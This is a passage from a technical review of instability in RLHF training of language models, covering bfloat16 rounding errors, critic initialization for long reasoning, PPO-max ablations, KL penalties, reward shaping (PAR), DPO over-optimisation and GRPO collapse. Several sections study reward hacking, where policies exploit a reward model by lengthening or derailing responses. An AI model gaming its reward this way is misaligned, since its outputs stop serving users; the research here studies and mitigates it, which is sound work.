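Rounding error from subtracting two nearly equal log-probabilities can explain at most part of a probability ratio of a million. Near -10, bfloat16 can only represent values 0.0625 apart, so rounding both log-probabilities can shift the ratio by about 6%. A ratio of a million would need an error of 13.8 in the difference between them. The rest of the error must have arisen earlier in the computation, or from updates that the first errors had pushed in the wrong direction.

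The test of the fixes changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which one mattered. On the 70-million-parameter model, a version without a reference model failed on its first small batch, while a version with all the safeguards completed all 250 steps. The completed run still brought no benefit, as the reward fell slightly and the estimated win rate against the SFT model was 48.6%.

In the same experiments, Haque and colleagues found a fault that is harder to notice than a crash. They used LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains small added matrices, but some combinations of standard libraries loaded those matrices as frozen too. The policy never changed, even though the program generated responses and computed losses as usual.

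Numerical precision also matters in larger models. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, traced instability to bfloat16 rounding, which makes the policy's probabilities differ between the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them. The ratio is then wrong before training starts, much as with dropout. Switching to FP16 made training more stable across several algorithms and in models as large as 14 billion parameters. FP16 also uses 16 bits, but it has a smaller range and steps eight times finer.

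Rounding can also erase an update entirely, a problem that *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) examines. For weights near 0.02, adjacent bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart. At a learning rate of 0.000003, an Adam step is roughly 40 times smaller than that gap, so the weight rounds back to its previous value. Training code often keeps a more precise copy of the weights in which small steps add up, but the rounded copy that generates the responses lags behind.

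### A critic that starts out tilted

The critic usually starts as a copy of the reward model, since both output a single number for a piece of text. Huang and colleagues recommend this and credit it with better early updates. But Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that it can make training fail when responses are long. They used ordinary PPO to train a 32-billion-parameter model that reasons at length before answering mathematics problems. Soon after training began, its responses became much shorter and its accuracy fell.

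The stray values in the summarisation example help explain the failure. A reward model tends to give unfinished text a low score, and the earlier the text is cut off, the lower the score. A critic should predict the reward that the finished response will earn. If it starts as a copy of the reward model, its predictions rise as the response nears completion, and PPO treats each rise as a better result than expected.

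Suppose the value model's predictions rise steadily from -5 to 0 over 100 tokens, or 0.05 per token. With $\lambda = 0.95$, these increases add up to an advantage of about 1.0 for the first token, whether the answer is right or wrong. For a token ten from the end, the advantage is only about 0.4. Implementations commonly subtract the average advantage, which leaves early tokens with a positive bias and late ones with a negative bias. Yuan and colleagues measured this bias and concluded that it made the policy favour early tokens and shorten its reasoning.

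The value of $\lambda$ makes it hard for the critic to recover. The critic's training targets usually come from the same calculation as the advantages, so the final reward's weight in those targets also shrinks, to 6.6% of its original value over 53 tokens and 0.6% over 100. In a long response, the critic therefore learns the values of early tokens almost entirely from its own predictions for later ones.

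In value-calibrated PPO, Yuan and colleagues address the two problems separately. Before PPO starts, they hold the policy fixed, generate responses and train the critic to predict the rewards those responses receive. During PPO, they use $\lambda = 1$ for the critic's targets, so the targets include the full reward, and a lower $\lambda$ for the policy's advantages. Setting $\lambda = 1$ adds noise, but this matters less for the critic because it is fitting an average. The policy learns better from steadier estimates.

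The method was tested on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school pupils, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. A model trained with ordinary PPO solved 5.6% of problems on a single attempt. Pre-training the critic raised this to 29.4%, and adding separate $\lambda$ values raised it to 41.9%. GRPO, which has no critic, reached 35.8%.

The run with "no separate values" of $\lambda$, which scored 29.4%, has the same AIME scores to the decimal as the $\lambda = 1$ run in a separate test of $\lambda$ for the policy. It therefore probably used $\lambda = 1$ for both the policy and the critic. If so, the drop from 41.9% reflects noisy advantages for the policy and doesn't show how a fading reward affects the critic.

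*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same company, gives firmer evidence on the critic's starting point. The full method, which adds several other changes, scored 60 on the 2024 AIME. Without critic pre-training, it scored 11, close to ordinary PPO's 5, and the responses collapsed in the same way.

Yuan and colleagues' runs had no reward model for the policy to exploit. A fixed rule gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and -1 for an incorrect one, with no KL penalty. This collapse therefore differs from pattern collapse, in which the reward rises as the text gets worse. Here the policy became worse at earning the reward, and checking its accuracy revealed the damage at once.

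Results also depend on how the critic is pre-trained. Yuan and colleagues got their best AIME score, 30.1%, with 100 steps of pre-training, compared with 20.6% for 50 steps and 25.1% for 150. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (*S3AC*, 2026) found that the critic's newly added output layer dominates its early gradients. Training code usually scales down the whole gradient when its total size exceeds a threshold. If the new layer's gradient has size 50 and the rest of the network's has size 0.5, a threshold of 1 shrinks both about fiftyfold, and the rest of the network barely learns. To avoid this, they started the new layer with small weights and raised the threshold to 10.

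Even after a steady start, the critic can be inaccurate. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) used both critic pre-training and $\lambda = 1$ and found that they weren't enough for the critic to learn well. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) describes critics whose predictions barely change through a response while the true chance of success changes sharply.

### Does response length explain the disagreement?

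In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had reached a milder conclusion about how to initialize the critic. They too suspected that a reward model was an imperfect starting point, since it scores whole responses while a critic must evaluate every token. They compared a critic copied from the reward model with one built from the SFT model with a random output layer, and with one trained before PPO until its prediction error was close to zero. They recommended pre-training the critic because it made early training steadier, but critics copied from the reward model and from the SFT model converged to similar results.

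Response length might explain the difference. Huang and colleagues' summaries had at most 53 tokens, and a copied critic with $\lambda = 0.95$ worked well. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open models, found that starting the critic from a general reward model gave the best results on GSM8K, whose school arithmetic problems need only a few lines of working. That training also used rewards for verifiably correct answers, so replacing human preferences with an answer check isn't enough to cause the collapse.

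Long responses probably cause harm because the final reward contributes practically nothing to the advantages of early tokens, so even a small bias from the critic's rising predictions decides the direction of the update. If the predictions rise by 5 over 8,000 tokens instead of 100, the bias on an early token shrinks from about 1.0 to about 0.01, but rescaling the advantages to a standard size, as many implementations do, can magnify it again.

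By that reasoning, though, Zheng and colleagues should have had trouble too. They used $\lambda = 0.9$ in their other experiments and probably here. With that value, a final reward has 0.4% of its weight 53 tokens back from the end of a response, and chat responses are often longer than that. Other differences may have prevented the problem. Zheng and colleagues tested the critics on top of PPO-max, whose KL penalty keeps the policy near the SFT model, while Yuan and colleagues had no such penalty. The reward model that Zheng and colleagues used also seems to have favoured long answers, and their collapsed policy wrote longer responses, so the reward would have counteracted a critic that pushed towards shorter ones.

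Yuan and colleagues suggest another factor: a badly matched critic does more harm to a policy that starts with a strong tendency to reason at length. Their policy had learned its reasoning format from only dozens of examples. The results are most consistent with response length being one cause among several, because the studies also differ in model, task, reward and KL penalty. A cleaner test would train one model on one task with a copied critic and vary only response length.

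## How well do PPO-max and later remedies work?

Zheng and colleagues settled on PPO-max after their vanilla run collapsed. It keeps the PPO algorithm and specifies seven implementation choices. They made these choices through ablations, experiments that add, remove or change one part of the training at a time.

| Ingredient | Purpose | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward normalisation and clipping | keeps scores within a set range | steadier, but warning signs kept growing |
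| KL penalty on each token | charges for drift from the SFT model | corrected the drift late in training |
| Critic pre-training | improves early advantage estimates | steadier start, similar end point |
| Gradient clipping | caps the size of one update | no clear difference |
| Small experience buffer | keeps the training data recent | very old data caused only late fluctuations |
| Pre-training loss | preserves general language ability | smaller fall in exam scores |
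| Clipped value loss | limits each change in the critic's predictions | conflicted with changes to the advantages |

### What the ablations support

Training runs followed the same course with or without dividing rewards by a running standard deviation. One likely reason is that Adam's steps barely depend on the overall size of the gradients, so rescaling every reward by the same factor has little effect on the policy.

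PPO-max also subtracts the mean and clips the result:

$$\tilde{r} = \text{clip}\left(\frac{r - \bar{r}}{s},\ -\delta,\ \delta\right)$$

Here $\bar{r}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of past rewards, and $\delta$ sets the range. One run used $\delta = 0.3$. If scores follow a bell curve, about three quarters of them fall outside that range, so the reward mostly reflects whether a response beat the past average. The run stayed stable for a while, but its monitoring metrics kept climbing, and Zheng and colleagues inferred that it would collapse with longer training. The running mean may contribute to the problem, because it rises with the policy's scores and so raises the score at which clipping begins.

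*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I: PPO* advises against combining several changes that scale, normalise or clip rewards, advantages or the value loss. Two combinations converged: scaled rewards with a clipped value loss, and normalised, clipped rewards with normalised, clipped advantages. PPO-max instead pairs clipped rewards with a clipped value loss. Perhaps the KL penalty makes this pairing work, but the ablations don't isolate the penalty's effect.

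An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over more tokens, was the most fragile option. It needed its own clipping threshold, and changing that threshold by 10% made training fail. Even when it worked, it had no obvious advantage over the KL penalty. Changing the range of PPO's ratio clipping had little effect and didn't stabilise training the way the KL penalty did.

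### Stable for 10,000 steps, but better than what?

With the full PPO-max recipe, training remained stable for 10,000 steps. Human annotators compared the resulting models with the SFT models used as starting points. On English harmlessness prompts, they preferred the PPO-max model 62% of the time and the SFT model 5%. On helpfulness prompts, the figures were 44% and 30%. The rest were ties, so excluding them, PPO-max won 93% of comparisons on harmlessness but 59% on helpfulness.

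Zheng and colleagues also used GPT-4 to compare their models with ChatGPT, on harmlessness only. The English model lost to ChatGPT in 45% of comparisons before PPO and 24% after it, while the Chinese model's loss rate fell from 37% to 29%. Both models still did worse than ChatGPT overall.

Training with PPO-max improved on supervised fine-tuning in these results, but nobody compared the final answers of the PPO-max and vanilla PPO models, so it is unknown which are better. The fairest comparison would be with a vanilla run stopped before it collapsed. Zheng and colleagues argue that the best results should come before collapse, so such a checkpoint might have done well. They also acknowledge that they aimed for stability more than final performance, and that stability does not guarantee better outcomes.

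The responses were generated with a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes a token less likely once it has appeared in the response. This could have hidden one symptom of collapse by discouraging loops within a response, though it would not stop a policy from giving every prompt the same stock opening.

After PPO, models also scored lower on C-Eval, a Chinese general-knowledge exam with about 13,000 multiple-choice questions. Mixing ordinary pre-training text into the updates made the drop smaller. The recipe for PPO-max includes this mixing, but "PPO-max" and the version with pre-training data are separate models in the C-Eval comparison, so it is unclear which version the annotators judged.

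### The dispute over the KL penalty

Zheng and colleagues consider limits on the policy the key to stable training, and they recommend the KL penalty over the alternatives. With a coefficient of 0.05, it corrected the drift late in training and allowed longer runs. They report that Anthropic used a coefficient of 0.001 in its 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant and found no significant effect.

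The difference in coefficients could explain this disagreement. At a KL divergence of 20, a coefficient of 0.05 subtracts 1.0 from the reward, while 0.001 subtracts 0.02. If rewards typically vary by about 1, the smaller penalty is negligible. The scale of the reward also matters, since multiplying every reward by ten weakens the penalty as much as dividing the coefficient by ten.

Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty and found that it did not change the true reward, as scored by their gold model, at a given KL from the initial policy. The penalty made the true reward level off earlier, so it worked like early stopping. It did raise the score from the imperfect reward model at a given KL, which makes a penalised run look better than it is.

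This is compatible with the penalty being critical for stability, because Zheng and colleagues measured how long training stayed stable, while Gao and colleagues measured quality at equal KL. A run that the penalty holds at the peak of the over-optimisation curve keeps the full gain, as does an unpenalised run stopped there. But developers rarely know where the peak is, and a penalty makes it safer to let a run continue.

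A KL penalty may also protect abilities that preference scores don't measure. Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with RLOO, a method closely related to GRPO that also has no critic. On Arena-Hard, a test of responses to difficult requests, the model scored 21.8 with the penalty and 22.1 without it. But on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, it scored 81% with the penalty and 68% without it.

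Studies still conflict on whether PPO's built-in restraint on each update works better than an explicit KL penalty. Gao and colleagues observed that the built-in restraint seemed to cause less over-optimisation, though they could not say why. Zheng and colleagues found that it did less for stability. Gao and colleagues used a synthetic judge and mostly default settings, and they warn that their findings on the penalty may be sensitive to those settings. Zheng and colleagues relied on training curves and did not compare the two methods at equal KL. Neither study shows which form of restraint gives better text.

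### Putting a ceiling on the reward

A KL penalty charges the policy for drifting, but an unbounded reward can always outweigh the charge. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, a paper first posted in February 2025 and later revised, limit the reward itself. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), also scores a response from the reference model to the same prompt and uses

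$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\sigma$, as in the reward model's loss, turns the lead into a predicted probability that a person would prefer the policy's response. A lead of 5 points already earns 0.993, and doubling that lead adds less than 0.01.

The ceiling also makes the KL penalty more effective, because gains in an unbounded reward could outweigh a penalty of any size. A policy identical to the reference model earns 0.5 on average, by symmetry, so exploitation can add at most another 0.5. At the coefficient of 0.005 that Fu and colleagues used, a policy with a KL above 100 must therefore have a lower total, after the penalty, than the reference model. At 0.05, the limit would be 10.

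The main experiment used PPO to train Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, for one pass over about 33,000 prompts. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the results. The length-corrected win rates below are against the SFT model on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. MT-Bench scores conversations out of 10.

| Reward used in PPO | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 50% | 4.56 |
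| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Normalised with running statistics | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Clipped with running statistics | 0% | 1.26 |
| Rescaled between running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

When asked for a presentation on computer chips in aerospace, the model trained on raw scores wrote about "enchanting architectural mosaics". Its responses were also more than twice as long as the SFT model's.

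The result casts some doubt on PPO-max because the failed run already had gradient clipping, a clipped value loss, a small buffer and a weak KL penalty, and adding either normalisation or clipping didn't fix it. But the run didn't test PPO-max directly. PPO-max uses both normalisation and clipping, pre-trains the critic and was developed with a KL coefficient ten times as large. The stronger penalty may matter most. When Fu and colleagues raised the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1, the reward model's score fell and the win rate rose.

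PAR held up when training ran twice as long, whereas the win rate of the minimum-maximum method declined. On a second dataset, the raw reward led to collapse with Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, and PAR prevented it. With Qwen3-4B-Base, neither reward caused a collapse and PAR had no clear benefit. Two of the researchers also judged 200 response pairs, and their win rates for PAR, 70% and 71.5%, were close to the automatic judge's 68.5%.

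Fu and colleagues found that PAR barely improved the best checkpoint of a run. Its main benefit was keeping quality high for longer, so it matters less exactly when training stops. The reward curve also becomes more useful, because it levels off while the win rate is still high. But PAR's ceiling on the reward doesn't correct the reward model itself. Above a predicted preference of about 0.8, the model's scores predicted the judge's verdicts poorly, and the policy still gains a little reward by going past that point.

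### Stabilising measures or a better reward model?

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, December 2025), an NVIDIA report on training reasoning models, allows a comparison between such measures and a stronger reward model. Its human-feedback stage used GRPO, so the results bear on RLHF in general rather than on PPO specifically. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the researchers needed several measures to keep training stable.

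One remedy was a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001. Another changed how the loss combines responses. Averaging over all tokens in a batch gives a 2,000-token response ten times the weight of a 200-token one, while averaging within each response first gives them equal weight. Wang and colleagues found that averaging within each response first limited growth in response length. They also bounded the reward by normalising it within each group of responses and applying tanh, which maps any number to between -1 and 1.

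| Measures, with the 7B reward model | Best step | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, style-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, average over tokens | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 |
| KL penalty, average within responses | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 |
| The same, plus bounded reward | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 |

Wang and colleagues report that the number of stable training steps rose from 350 to 950. Each row gives the best checkpoint before collapse, so the measures delayed collapse but may not have prevented it. All three runs also used the KL penalty, so the table can't show its effect. Bounding the reward raised the ordinary score but lowered the style-corrected score, so some of that gain may reflect presentation more than substance.

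The measures were unnecessary with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. In tests with a different policy, the best checkpoint scored 90.0 with all of them and 91.0 with no KL penalty, no bound and averaging over tokens. When the researchers varied only the reward model, training with the 7B version tended to raise scores by lengthening responses, while response length stayed much more stable with the 72B version. They also took their RLHF prompts from the reward model's own training data, because unfamiliar prompts often led to instability or collapse.

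This fits the earlier finding that larger reward models reduce over-optimisation. It also suggests improving the reward model first, and using the stabilising measures when that is too expensive or training still shows signs of trouble. Wang and colleagues likewise recommend the measures only for unstable runs.

### Does changing the algorithm remove the problem?

A modest change is to replace PPO's ratio clipping. Çağatan and colleagues subtract a penalty that grows with the square of the ratio's distance from 1:

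$$\rho_t \hat{A}_t - \frac{|\hat{A}_t|}{2\epsilon}(\rho_t - 1)^2$$

With an advantage of 1 and $\epsilon = 0.2$, this objective peaks at a ratio of 1.2. At 1.3 its slope is -0.5, so the update lowers the ratio, whereas the clipped objective is flat there. In the RLHF experiments with Llama, responses stopped growing longer and the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 7.3% to 11.3%, but the Arena-Hard score fell slightly, from 21.8 to 20.1. In the mathematics experiments, the method delayed collapse under heavy reuse of old responses, but two of the three model sizes still collapsed at 16 passes over each batch.

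Direct preference methods depart further from standard PPO training. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model, a critic or newly generated responses. Its loss falls as the policy raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model. Over-optimisation may still occur without a separate reward model.

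Methods such as DPO, which train without a separate reward model, also over-optimise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two related methods to train models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. As they allowed more KL divergence, GPT-4 judged the summaries to be better at first and then worse. With loose KL limits, the models often peaked after a quarter of the data and then declined. The curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to PPO also described these results well. This happens partly because the loss constrains only the gap in probability between two responses. Both can become less likely while the gap widens, and the loss does not control which other responses become more likely.

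Direct methods such as DPO can still be the better choice. When Fu and colleagues trained Llama3.1-8B, DPO reached a win rate of about 74%. With GRPO on the raw reward, the win rate fell from 68% to 52% as the reward rose. PAR reduced this decline but did not prevent it, and the win rate ended at about 62%. On Gemma2-2B, however, PPO with PAR beat DPO.

GRPO removes the critic and its errors, but it has a different weakness because it gives every token in a response the same advantage. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied models that learn to answer questions by calling a search engine. If the model makes a good search and then answers wrongly, the update penalises the search along with the answer. By step 140, about 60% of the wrong responses began with a correct search. The probability of correct responses started to fall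 while the reward was still rising. After about step 120, that probability dropped sharply, the gradients exploded and training collapsed.

Deng and colleagues say earlier studies of search agents found PPO comparatively stable, but they do not report a PPO run themselves. PPO may be more stable because its critic can value a good search separately from the answer that follows. Their remedy for GRPO was a penalty that applies only when a response's actions lose probability, and only to the tokens responsible. It improved average results over ordinary GRPO by 37% on a 7-billion-parameter model and 45% on a 3-billion-parameter one. The failure they addressed differs from pattern collapse because the reward came from correct answers and entropy rose sharply before training broke down.

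By 2026, PPO was no longer the obvious default. In February, Çağatan and colleagues still listed it among the dominant algorithms for training language models after pretraining, but called GRPO "now standard" for reasoning. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) credited GRPO with much of the recent progress on tasks with checkable answers. These are researchers' descriptions of their field, not counts of what developers use, but NVIDIA's choice of GRPO for human feedback also suggests a shift away from PPO. GRPO keeps much of PPO, normally including the clipped probability ratio, so mismatched temperatures, dropout and rounding errors can still distort its updates.
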